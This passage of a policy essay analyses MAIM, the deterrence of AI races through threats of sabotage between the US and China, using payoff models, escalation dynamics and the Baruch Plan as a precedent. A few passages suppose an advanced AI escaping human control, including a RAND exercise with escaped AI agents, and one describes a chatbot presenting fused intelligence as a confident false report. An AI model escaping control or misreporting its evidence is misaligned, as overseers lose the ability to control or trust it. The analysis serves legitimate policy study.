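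The leader's threat to retaliate also has weaknesses. Suppose the United States promises to answer an attack on its AI projects by attacking China's. Mueller, citing his essay with Rehman and Mazarr, compares this to a chess exchange in which the losing side gives up a rook to take a queen, and thinks a state that is falling behind might gladly accept such a trade. To deter China, the United States would have to threaten something China values more, which could mean a larger war that it does not want either. Mueller is confident that both countries' nuclear forces discourage large attacks, but he is equally sure that a subtle or limited attack could fall below the level at which anyone would expect a nuclear response, and that nobody knows exactly where that level is.

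How much each side cares may then decide who backs down. In his own chapter of the collection, Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, which goes to the side willing to run the greater risk. The comparison supports the case for MAIM, although Fearon does not use it that way, because a rival that fears for its survival should accept more risk than a leader that would only miss a chance to dominate. Delaney similarly argues that the American public cares little about gaining a decisive advantage and a great deal about avoiding nuclear war. He recognizes that hawks might still persuade the government that giving way to Chinese threats was weakness, although the government could avoid that charge by saying that it had slowed down because of its own safety worries.

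The threat will not deter the side that is ahead in AI if that side thinks its rival is bluffing. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, and Mueller finds many recent cases in which American and Russian leaders failed to carry out threats. In the TIME article, MAIM's proponents want the United States to make clear that it will retaliate against any destabilising project, and to expand its ability to launch cyberattacks. Public commitments can make a threat more believable, because a political leader who abandons one suffers politically. But political leaders like to keep their options open, and may not want to promise a war over a threshold that nobody can identify clearly. The most binding commitment would be an automatic response with no human decision, which Mueller mentions as the extreme case, like the doomsday machine imagined by the nuclear strategist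 Herman Kahn. An automatic response would be a terrible idea for AI, given the rate of false alarms.

The escalation ladder is a more practical remedy. Delaney thinks a state can show it is serious by moving from cyberattacks to heavier attacks, without first making a dramatic threat. He also thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if war had already broken out over Taiwan. In the model, K would then be lower because the two countries would already be suffering much of the damage. However, if the threat becomes believable only after a war has started, it is of little use for preventing that war.

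### How the nuclear comparison fares

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that they think make mutual assured destruction work, and judge whether sabotage of AI projects has each of them.

| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Does MAIM have it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | No | AI may improve in small steps, with nothing as unmistakable as a nuclear strike |
| Threats are visible in time | No | States may conceal or disperse projects, and outsiders may misjudge what an AI can do |
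| The attacker is identifiable | No | AI could imitate another country's methods or attack without a clear operator |
| The ability to retaliate survives a first strike | Unclear | Nobody knows what future AI attacks could disable |
| Retaliation succeeds | Unclear | Developers could rebuild damaged sites or move training elsewhere |
| Owners are unlikely to lose control of the weapon | Unclear | An advanced AI might escape human control |
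| Both sides understand the situation | Not yet | Countries do not yet act on the logic of MAIM |

Hendrycks and Khoja reject the comparison as a test because they think MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution. They are right that the rival's decision to strike does not require attribution. Anonymity even makes the threat more believable, since a rival that expects to stay hidden has less retaliation to fear and so a lower K. Retaliation is more complicated, because a rival that strikes first does not need forces that can survive an attack but does need its own attack to work. Wildeford and Delaney's doubts about whether a retaliatory strike would succeed apply equally to a preventive one.

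The lack of a second strike also leaves MAIM with nothing to fall back on. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the contrast with a formal model. In a nuclear standoff, a state gains from striking first only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)W) / π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, W is the damage from nuclear war and I is the upfront cost of acting. Put W at 1,000 and I at 10. If a first strike has a 90 per cent chance of disarming the enemy, a prize worth about 122 would justify it. At 50 per cent the prize would have to be worth 1,020, and at 10 per cent it would have to be worth 9,100. When both sides have secure forces, π is close to zero and almost no prize is large enough, so each can afford to wait.

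According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a state that waits in an AI race cannot make up for a mistake by retaliating afterwards. The leader will either control what it has built and dominate the follower completely, or lose control and ruin both states. The follower therefore has to act before the project is finished. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the winner's domination would be total.

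Hendrycks and Khoja switch the comparison from MAD to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, but red lines and visibility are no less important there. Wildeford and Delaney point out that countries other than the official nuclear powers are forbidden to build a nuclear weapon at all, and that this line is also fairly clear and visible. A rival that cannot tell which act is forbidden in AI will have a low b, whichever comparison is used.

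The danger of losing control of the AI is the one feature that may help MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney count it as a difference from nuclear weapons, which stay where their owners put them. But a leader that fears its own AI has less reason to finish the project, and its rivals have more reason to stop it. Suppose C is 60 and a finished project has a 30 per cent chance of escaping control, which would leave the leader no better off than a successful attack. Finishing is then worth 52 to the leader instead of 100, and a 29 per cent chance of sabotage is enough to deter it, instead of 50 per cent. This works only if the leader's government believes the danger is real.

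Mutual understanding is necessary because the leader acts on its own estimate of p, the chance that an attack would succeed. If the true chance is 60 per cent and the leader thinks it is 20 per cent, it will make its bid for power and suffer the attack. A rival's greater capability helps deter the leader only if the leader knows about it, and intelligence services rarely reveal the weaknesses they have found in an enemy's computers.

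### Whether rivals have enough to fear

The rival's decision also depends on D, the harm it expects from a foreign superintelligence. Fearon's 1995 model explains why a state that expects to decline might attack. Thirty years later, he argued that AI is unlikely to cause that kind of decline in a country with nuclear weapons, because such a country can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent of the population of the United States, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Even enormous economic growth in an AI-enabled state would not change that.

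AI would remove this protection only if it made possible either a first strike that left the enemy no usable weapons or an almost perfect defence. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of things would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. Fearon does not see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could make the task harder by using decoys, isolating its command systems from outside networks or, in a suggestion Fearon passes on, keeping missile submarines in large lakes such as Superior or Baikal.

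A perfect defence seems no easier to Fearon. It would have to stop hypersonic missiles whose paths change unpredictably, as well as bombs delivered by other means. He asks why a government could not smuggle small nuclear devices into a country if traffickers can smuggle in huge quantities of drugs. He allows that AI might overcome these obstacles if it could control people's minds, but other problems might then be more serious than nuclear weapons.

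Fearon also objects to the assumption that superintelligence could do anything the laws of physics permit. He says that anyone who believed this should want to destroy all work on superintelligence everywhere at once. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power.

If Fearon is right, the threat of sabotage is weaker but less necessary. With s at 0.6 and K at 30, a rival that estimates D at below 50 will not strike even when certain that a bid is under way. But domination would also be worth less to the leader. With V at 50 and no added cost, the chance of disablement needed to deter it falls from 80 to 60 per cent.

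Fearon's argument does not cover every fear. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that might themselves threaten security, so a rival that mainly fears losing control of AI has as much reason to attack as before. He also concedes that AI could weaken today's nuclear forces and that restoring them could be dangerous and costly. Delaney agrees that disarming a nuclear power would be very hard, and suggests that a botched attempt might leave dozens of warheads. Those would be a powerful deterrent, but a government could still fear that they would not be enough.

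Mueller argues that the decision to attack depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what AI can do. A government that wrongly expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has the same incentive to attack as one that is right. Mueller recalls that Japan saw its strategic position as desperate in 1941 and began a war that proved disastrous, and can imagine Chinese leaders feeling much the same if they faced a decisive defeat in AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also says that unjustified fears could make states quick to act in a crisis. Mueller therefore advises a leading state to avoid overselling AI's military potential. The US government would struggle to follow this advice because it has much less influence over what is said about AI than companies that have to impress investors.

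Deterrence can also fail if leaders are not worried enough about a rival's AI project. MIRI asks why states with such a strong motive have not already gone beyond export controls to threats or sabotage. One possible answer is that they do not yet expect to be dominated. Delaney reports that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A commenter on his review thinks Chinese technology executives will always be able to assure their government that China is only slightly behind.

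China may also think it can copy what the Americans build. Mueller and Delaney both consider this "fast follower" strategy, and Mueller observes that preventive attacks might then look counterproductive, since they would damage the research that Chinese spies hoped to collect. Deterrence also depends on the speed of progress. Delaney expects that very fast AI progress would take China by surprise, and that with slow progress the United States might never gain a decisive lead. Conditions for deterrence are best between these extremes, at a pace of months to years.

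The leader can influence its rivals' beliefs too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries if it gained a decisive advantage. Adversaries who were sure that it meant to trample them would be hard to reassure, but if they were uncertain, signs of restraint might keep their concern below the level that would lead to preventive war. In the model, if D falls from 100 to 50, the rival will not strike, whatever it believes. That makes war less likely, but it also removes the leader's reason to fear sabotage. If the leader's good intentions did not last, the backstop would depend on how quickly its rivals changed their minds.

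### What Delaney's 25 per cent measures

In his review of the MAIM literature, published on 9 December 2025, Delaney estimates a chance of about 25 per cent that these pressures delay AI by at least six months. This figure is the product of the three probabilities described earlier. It is not the chance that all the conditions for stable deterrence hold, and Delaney says it is a further question whether the standoff would then last for years.

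The estimate is also of little use for judging whether the threat would deter the United States from making a bid. Delaney's second step requires Chinese attacks to cause the six-month delay. If the United States believed the threat and never made a bid, there would be no attacks, and the step would fail even though the threat had worked. Delaney recognises that Washington might choose not to race, or not to race visibly, if it expected China to attack and expected to back down itself, but he does not estimate how likely that is.

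The multiplication itself is sound, because each figure after the first assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. Even for the product to reach 50 per cent, each step would need a probability of about 79 per cent if all were equally likely.

One reader replied to Delaney with higher figures: 90 per cent that China will be worried enough to sabotage American AI, 95 per cent that it will use the milder methods, and 70 per cent that the United States will back down. These multiply to about 60 per cent. But the reader put the chance of direct strikes at only 20 per cent, and using that figure in place of the 95 lowers the product to about 13 per cent. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as sabotage. Delaney requires a six-month delay, whereas the reader's 95 per cent includes cyber operations that may cause a much shorter one.

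The reader expects a few years of persistent, low-level sabotage that delays superintelligence by at most a few years and leads to little agreed restraint. Cheaper training could then end that period. If developers keep cutting the computing power they need to a third each year, a training run that costs a billion dollars today will cost about $4 million in five years, and a government could run it at a site that no rival knows to attack.

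## Escalation and the pressure to strike first

Persistent sabotage would stay at a low level only if neither government came to fear something much worse. Crisis stability is the extent to which both sides lack an incentive to strike first when tension is high. MAIM strains this stability because its main threat is an attack on a state that has not yet attacked anyone.

### When waiting stops being the best reply

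Thomas Schelling described the danger in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in a chapter on the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar may foresee this and shoot first. Schelling asked whether a temptation to strike first, too weak to cause an attack by itself, could grow as each side guesses at the other's guesses until one of them attacks.

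Suppose two states each have an advanced AI project, and each must decide whether to wait or attack the other. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one state, and the other state faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **State waits** | 100 | 0 |
| **State strikes** | 60 | 30 |

Peace is the best outcome for both. A state that strikes alone keeps its project but pays for the attack and its aftermath. If q is the chance that the rival will strike, waiting is worth 100(1 − q) and striking is worth 60(1 − q) + 30q. Waiting is the better choice as long as

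q < G / (G + H)

where G is what a state gives up by attacking a rival that would have waited (here 40), and H is what it saves by attacking when the rival attacks too (here 30). The limit is therefore 57 per cent. Different stakes move it a long way:

| Situation | Value of striking alone | Value of waiting while the rival strikes | Waiting is best if the chance of attack is below |
|---|---|---|---|
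| As above | 60 | 0 | 57% |
| A surprise attack does lasting damage | 60 | −60 | 31% |
| Attacking costs little | 90 | 0 | 25% |
| Both of these | 90 | −60 | 10% |
| The victim can hit back at full strength | 60 | 30 | 100% |
| Striking alone is better than peace | 110 | 0 | Never |

By the 10 per cent row, a one-in-ten chance of attack has become enough to make either state strike first. Neither is more aggressive than in the top row, and each still prefers peace to any other outcome.

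A rival's chance of attacking also depends on how likely it thinks it is to be attacked, which is how Schelling's compounding starts. Suppose each government is unsure what kind of leadership it faces. It sees a 10 per cent chance that the other side will strike whatever happens, and a 15 per cent chance that the other side will strike only if it puts its own risk of being attacked at 10 per cent or more. It sees a 20 per cent chance that this threshold is 25 per cent, a 25 per cent chance that it is 45 per cent, and a 30 per cent chance that it is 57 per cent.

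Reckless leaderships alone make the risk of attack 10 per cent. That is enough to make the nervous ones attack too, which raises the risk to 25 per cent and leads the next group to attack. The risk climbs to 45, then 70, then 100 per cent, and both states attack although nine in ten of the possible leaderships wanted peace. If five percentage points moved from the nervous group to the most patient one, a difference too small for any intelligence service to measure in a foreign government, the risk would rise from 10 to 20 per cent and stop there.

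In the table's last row, each side does better by attacking even if its rival is certain to wait, so it has a reason to strike without fearing an attack. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from it to model the United States and China. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, the option of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that come with AI breakthroughs, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only once the model includes shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control.

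If rival governments would both rather have peace, they can remove the pressure to strike first by convincing each other that no attack is coming. Such assurances achieve nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, where each government does better by attacking even if it expects the other to hold back. Governments may face both situations at once, since a deniable hack could easily be worth more than leaving the rival alone, while a missile strike on a nuclear power is almost certainly worth less.

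### The hair trigger and the spiral

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warn of a hair-trigger balance because it is hard to know when a rival's project becomes dangerous. In a passage that Mazarr quotes, they expect each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", with a great risk of misperception. In the game, this fear lowers the value of peace. A government that sees a 40 per cent chance of being dominated by a rival that finishes superintelligence would value peace at 60 instead of 100, the same as striking alone. Above 40 per cent, it should strike even if it is certain that its rival has no plans to attack.

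In an essay for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold describes a "preemptive spiral". The leading state reasons that its rival will attack if it believes superintelligence is near, and that it would lose everything in such an attack, so it attacks first. The rival can follow this reasoning, which gives it a motive to attack even earlier. Arnold adds that an anxious government may prefer to suffer retaliation rather than accept permanent subordination, and so may not wait for better information.

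The spiral has a weak point that Arnold does not discuss, which is that destroying a country's data centres does not disarm it. If China wrecked a large American site, the United States would still have its missiles and hackers, and could wreck a Chinese site the next day. Being slower would then be only a small disadvantage, as in the row of the table where the victim can hit back at full strength, so each side could wait. Nuclear planners worried about surprise attacks because these could destroy the weapons the victim would need to retaliate, such as bombers on a runway or missiles in a weak silo.

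Two developments would restore the spiral. One is sabotage that depends on AI. If a state's best cyberweapons run in the same data centres as its frontier project, a strike on the data centres would also remove its means of retaliating. The other is an attack by the leader on its rival's means of sabotage, which follows from Arnold's reasoning. The leader gains little from bombing the project of a state that is behind. It has more reason to fear the rival's missile bases, command networks and cyber units, and a sudden attack on those could look like the start of a nuclear war. Miles Brundage warns, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent.

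Crisis stability depends on retaliation, although the decision to sabotage a bid for dominance may not. Each side can stay calm only if it is confident it could still sabotage the other after being attacked.

### What an agreed ladder changes

Hendrycks and Khoja blame these dangers, too, on the race itself. They go further than some of their critics and write that among rational states without cooperative measures "escalation is unavoidable". Their case for MAIM is that governments under this pressure can start with mild responses that they have discussed in advance.

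This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM invented the problem. An escalation ladder also helps by lowering q, as the game suggests, because a government that has agreed to treat a small intrusion as a warning has less reason to see it as the start of a general attack.

But the ladder comes with other measures that change the stakes. Under MAIM, states would leave their projects exposed and prepare to disrupt each other's, which makes attacking easier and a surprise attack more damaging. Suppose an agreed ladder halves the feared chance of a major attack, from 40 to 20 per cent. A government that strikes first when it puts that chance above 31 per cent would have struck before and will now wait. If exposure has meanwhile lowered its limit to 10 per cent, it will strike anyway. Whether the ladder discourages a first strike more than exposure encourages one is an open question, and Hendrycks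 and Khoja's reply does not settle it. They also compare MAIM with an unmanaged race, whereas Mazarr compares it with promises of restraint and better defences, which are harder for MAIM to improve on.

If limited attacks seem unlikely to escalate, governments may also be more willing to carry them out. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox: two states that are confident neither will start a nuclear war may feel free to fight smaller ones. If the United States and China had 20 serious cyber incidents a year, and each had a 1 per cent chance of escalating out of control, the chance of at least one doing so would be 18 per cent in one year and 63 per cent over five.

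### How sabotage could turn into war

An incident can escalate before anyone has damaged anything. Access that lets a spy read a laboratory's training records often lets the spy corrupt them too, so a defender who finds an intruder cannot tell from the break-in alone whether the intruder came to spy or to sabotage. Aircraft posed a similar problem in the Cold War. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 collecting air samples near the North Pole strayed over Soviet territory, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that such a plane could easily be mistaken for a nuclear bomber. MAIM relies on espionage to keep the peace, so it would produce many more such encounters, at the moments when both sides were most nervous.

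Covert damage can also lead to escalation, because the victim may blame the wrong party or blame somebody for an accident. Even if untraceable sabotage can deter, a government whose most important training run has collapsed will want to know who did it, and if the evidence is weak it will probably suspect its main rival. In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller includes assassination, along with cyberattack and sabotage, among the methods that could remain hidden. The death of a leading researcher would put a government under far more public pressure to respond than a corrupted file would.

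Officials investigating an attack may also have to consider whether a rogue AI was responsible. In one exercise in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants played US officials advising the president on national security and had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that had escaped control. Establishing who or what was responsible emerged as a central need because the international response depended on it. An exercise like this shows what information officials would ask for, but not whether they would get it in time.

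Once a victim has decided whom to blame, it has to choose a target. A state that is ahead in AI would gain little from an equal exchange of data centres, so it may hit something else that its rival values, such as a port or a satellite network. The two sides have no common scale for comparing these losses, and people tend to feel their own losses more keenly than those they inflict. The exchange can therefore escalate even if both governments sincerely believe their responses are proportionate. If each side counts its own losses at one and a half times what the other side thinks they are, and each tries only to match the last blow, an exchange that begins with damage of 10 continues with 15, 22.5 and 34, and reaches 51 at the fifth blow.

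A large enough cyberattack could bring nuclear forces into the dispute without anyone intending to use them. An American president who wanted to remind the attacker that a nuclear response was possible might put bombers on alert or send more submarines to sea. A state would also take those steps before a first strike, so the rival would have to judge whether it was seeing a warning or preparations for an attack, possibly while its own networks were failing. The cyberattack could make that judgement harder if the systems that warn of nuclear launches shared power or communications with the civilian targets.

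AI may also mislead leaders. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches is not enough, because AI in the sensors and intelligence systems they rely on could give them false confidence in their information.

### The Chinese ship

An incident in the spring of 2026 shows how this can happen. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept it. CNN made the episode public on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

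*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an AI chatbot misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, and it based its answer on a combination of public information and classified intercepts. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report, so it looked like any other. Officials discovered the error when they looked more closely at the evidence, by which time aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board.

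All of this comes from four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026) notes that CNN also could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

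The well-supported part of the story is that the US military came close to using force against a Chinese vessel because of a false report. One of the sources said the report "almost started a war", and The Intercept repeated the claim in its headline, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). That is possible but far from certain, because Beijing might have answered the boarding of a merchant ship with only a furious protest.

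In this incident, the Americans had to judge whether a rival was secretly helping to build a dangerous capability. MAIM requires the same kind of judgement, although the incident had nothing to do with sabotaging AI projects. Nobody had deceived the Americans. The chatbot merged two sorts of evidence into one confident claim, which would have looked to a reader like two sources agreeing. The familiar format then removed a clue that might have made somebody check sooner. According to Schuler, CNN found that the US military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI output.

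The outcome is somewhat reassuring, since a check of the underlying intelligence stopped the operation. But this was an easy case, because a ship carries a fixed cargo that a boarding party can inspect, and waiting another day would probably have done the United States little harm. A government that thought a rival was weeks from superintelligence would have less time, and its analysts could not settle the question by inspecting cargo.

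### States outside the race

Most of this reasoning assumes two rivals, but Hendrycks and Khoja also consider a third country such as Russia, which has a large nuclear arsenal and a weak AI programme. They think it might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leaders' projects or stealing their best models.

Russia has hardly any frontier AI for others to sabotage, so a threat to its data centres would not restrain it. The lower rungs of the escalation ladder may also be of little use to it. China can delay an American project for six months and use the time to catch up. Russia would still be far behind after the delay, and would have to interfere repeatedly with the projects of at least two countries. Its strongest means of pressure is its nuclear arsenal, so it might threaten nuclear war much sooner than China would.

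A bargain between the United States and China to share control of superintelligence could make Russia's position worse. The two countries would have less reason to sabotage each other, but a state without a share, such as Russia, would face both of them together. That state might try to break up the bargain by sabotaging an American project and making China look responsible.

Deterrence is stronger when more states are capable of sabotage, because a leader has to expect that at least one of them will act. But accidents also become more likely, because any of these states could attack by mistake. If five states each have a 5 per cent chance of mistakenly attacking an AI project in a given year, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is about 23 per cent.

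### How likely an attack is

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) set out the conditions that make preventive war more or less likely and apply them to three ways a race to AGI could lead to such a war. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI seems more likely than an attack to prevent a monopoly.

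This result rests on political reasoning, since no state has yet been in this position, and the estimate of "low" is not quantified. It is still a useful corrective to scenarios in which a frightened laggard attacks the leader. A state without AGI has to act on uncertain evidence against an opponent that may be stronger, whereas a state with AGI knows what it has built, can use it to plan the attack, and may see its advantage shrinking as others catch up.

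The leader in a power-sharing agreement can use the same methods of sabotage as its rivals, and it could use them against the projects of partners to which it has promised a share. Partners that leave sites exposed to maintain mutual vulnerability would make this sabotage easier.

Burdette and Demelash's work also raises a difficulty for people who advise governments. The newsletter Import AI summarizes their answer to whether the AI race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". Telling leaders how much AI could change the world may therefore make them more willing to attack, but leaving them uninformed is also risky because they could misread a sudden breakthrough.

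Games give some support to this link between belief and aggression. In another scenario in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants faced a crash programme in China and an American company that said it had reached AGI. They had to judge whether such technical claims were true. Those who believed that being first brought a large advantage favoured a more aggressive response. The developers of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the AI race, report that governments in the game that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the developers have grown more worried about this over time.

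These results show that intelligent people can persuade themselves to attack, but they provide little evidence of how often real governments would. Players know the game will end in a few hours, and a designer who sets up a race to transformative AI has already persuaded them that the stakes are enormous.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among five kinds of catastrophe that AI could cause, defining a catastrophe as an event at least as bad as the deaths of 100 million people. The risk of preventive war is greatest when a state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others, so the commitment problem that undermines power-sharing also drives escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to build AGI makes such catastrophes substantially more likely, and that cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence,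 carries much smaller risks.

They illustrate the case for racing with a prisoner's dilemma. Each state gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They object that this leaves out dangers the winner would share, and that one state's choice influences the other's. A small change to the payoffs shows how much the objection could matter. If racing adds a danger that lowers the racer's payoff by 1.5, racing alone yields 2.5, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. If both race, each gets 0.5, which is still better than being the only one to hold back. Each state should then hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. This makes the game like Schelling's, in which reassurance can work.

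That supports deterrence as long as the threat of sabotage persuades states to slow down. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis described, the players sabotaged each other and kept racing. A world like that would have the dangers of both the race and the sabotage.

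## Using the threat to hold parties to a power-sharing agreement

A threat of sabotage is of little use if both sides keep racing and attacking each other. It may work better combined with an agreement, because the leader then gains something by holding back. Rivals can use the threat to press the leader to negotiate before anyone signs, and to punish a breach while the agreement is in force. If the leader later learns to protect its project, the rivals will have to rely on whatever they secured beforehand.

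### Bringing the leader to the table

Hendrycks and Khoja describe escalation ladders, transparency and verification as "the scaffolding for legitimately enforceable agreements". They reason that wary governments will not accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop violations, and that no government will hurry to build the tools for this without a strong motive. Fear of sabotage supplies that motive, and may also push a reluctant state into a deal that benefits both sides. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to break any AI treaty that isn't backed by a threat of force, because each will suspect the others of working in secret.

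Threats could plausibly make an agreement easier to enforce, but it is less clear that they make one more likely. Wildeford and Delaney point out that by accepting MAIM, the United States would lock in the present balance of power and give up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. Fear of war could instead drive the United States into a settlement it should have refused, and an agreement signed under threat is weak evidence of how the leader will behave once the threat has gone.

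The deterrence model shows what an agreement adds. As before, let winning be worth 100 to the leader (V), and let being disabled cost it an extra 60 (C). If restraint means only holding back, its value R might be 20. If the two sides develop AI together and the leader keeps half the proceeds, R might be 50. The chance of disablement, p, needed to deter the leader then falls from

1 − (20 + 60)/(100 + 60) = 0.50

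to

1 − (50 + 60)/(100 + 60) ≈ 0.31

A rival whose attack had only a one-in-three chance of working could hold the leader to an equal split of power, but could not make the leader give up AI without getting anything in return.

The rival should also settle for less than it could extract, because the leader will keep comparing the terms with a bid as the threat weakens. When p is 0.8, a bid is worth −28 to the leader, so it would accept almost any terms to avoid an attack. But a bid is worth 20 when p is 0.5, and 50 when p is 0.31. At the start, the leader would therefore readily accept terms that leave it with 20, but it would gain by breaking them once p drops below 0.5. Terms that leave it with 50 would be worth keeping until p drops below 0.31.

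### Punishing a breach

A power-sharing agreement can define violations in writing, so rivals don't have to guess which acts amount to a bid for dominance. The United States proposed such a rule for nuclear energy on 14 June 1946, when its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium. Nobody else could lawfully carry out these activities, so seeing anyone else do so would be an "unambiguous danger signal". Similarly, if an AI agreement reserved all frontier training for a joint project, inspectors wouldn't have to judge the purpose of any other project.

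Baruch's main addition to an earlier American plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, was punishment. The report had deliberately left out enforcement, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants, and he insisted that no great power be able to escape them by using its Security Council veto. He estimated that a country that seized a working plant could have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate. Under Forethought's draft AI treaty, the United States could block enforcement against itself, which is the weakness Baruch wanted to avoid.

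The Soviet Union rejected the plan. It wanted existing bombs banned before any system of control was set up, and it would not give up its veto. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and Molotov followed the matter closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable, so different wording on enforcement might have changed nothing. Moscow also disliked the order of the concessions. One of the authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and take control of it, while the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the whole system was working.

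Even without a veto, a majority could have voted for penalties against the United States but could not have imposed them by force, because only the United States had the bomb. A power-sharing agreement on AI has to let the weaker parties restrain the leader, whereas Baruch's plan would have done the reverse. This requires both a workable voting rule and the physical means to enforce the vote.

The proposal for Multi-Sovereign MAIM tries to provide both. An international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier computing power at a few monitored sites. It would respond to minor violations by withholding its best models from the offender, to more serious ones by withholding all its advanced models, and to the most serious by reducing the offender's access to computing power. Member states would also hold remote off-switches, which a minority (perhaps 30 per cent) could use to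 stop a dangerous project. As a last resort, any state with the means could attack a site on its own.

With such a low threshold, a group of states would find it hard to protect a violator, but members could also shut down a harmless project by mistake. Suppose ten members vote independently on every alarm, and each votes to halt a real bid 60 per cent of the time and a harmless project 5 per cent of the time.

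| Votes needed for a halt | Chance of halting a harmless project | Chance of halting a real bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 40% | Over 99% |
| 3 of 10 | 1% | 99% |
| 6 of 10 | Almost none | 63% |
| 10 of 10 | Almost none | Under 1% |

The 30 per cent rule does very well here, while a unanimity rule, which lets any member veto a halt, would almost never stop a project. But real governments do not judge independently. Three allies that relied on the same mistaken report could halt a harmless project, and three dissatisfied members could threaten a halt to get a larger share.

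A successful agreement may also make its members less willing to enforce it. If their share of the benefits comes from the data centres they would switch off, a shutdown hurts them too. Hendrycks and colleagues expect economies to become so dependent on AI that shutting it down becomes prohibitively expensive. Suppose a rival has a switch that is 95 per cent reliable, and expects a shutdown to avert 100 units of harm but do it 30 units of harm. It will act if it thinks a breach is at least 32 per cent likely. If it would also lose 50 units of shared benefits, it will wait until it is 84 per cent sure. This makes the milder penalties useful, because a member can support them on weaker evidence.

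### When the threat wears off

So far p has been constant. Barnett and Scher ask whether rivals could keep sabotaging each other indefinitely, given that each side uses up its methods and strengthens its defences. They suggest that the number of methods that still work might fall to zero, which would make the arrangement unstable in the long run.

Suppose that an attack has an 80 per cent chance of success on the day the parties sign, and that this chance halves every year. The leader gains by breaking the agreement after

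log₂[0.8(V + C)/(V − R)]

years. If the agreement is worth 20 to the leader, that is about eight months. If it is worth 50, the agreement lasts about sixteen. The rate of decline is invented, but changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Terms | How long the leader prefers to keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| Leader's share worth 20 | 8 months |
| Leader's share worth 50 | 16 months |
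| Leader's share worth 80 | 32 months |
| Share worth 50, and an attack is 95% reliable at signing | 19 months |
| Share worth 50, and reliability halves every two years | 33 months |
| Share worth 50, and reliability never falls below 35% | Indefinitely |

Starting with better weapons gains the rival only three months. Slowing the decline helps much more, and a high enough lower limit on p solves the problem completely. The limit has to be just above 31 per cent if the share is 50, and above 50 per cent if the share is 20. A generous share therefore reduces how vulnerable the parties have to remain, which may be the best reason for combining it with a threat.

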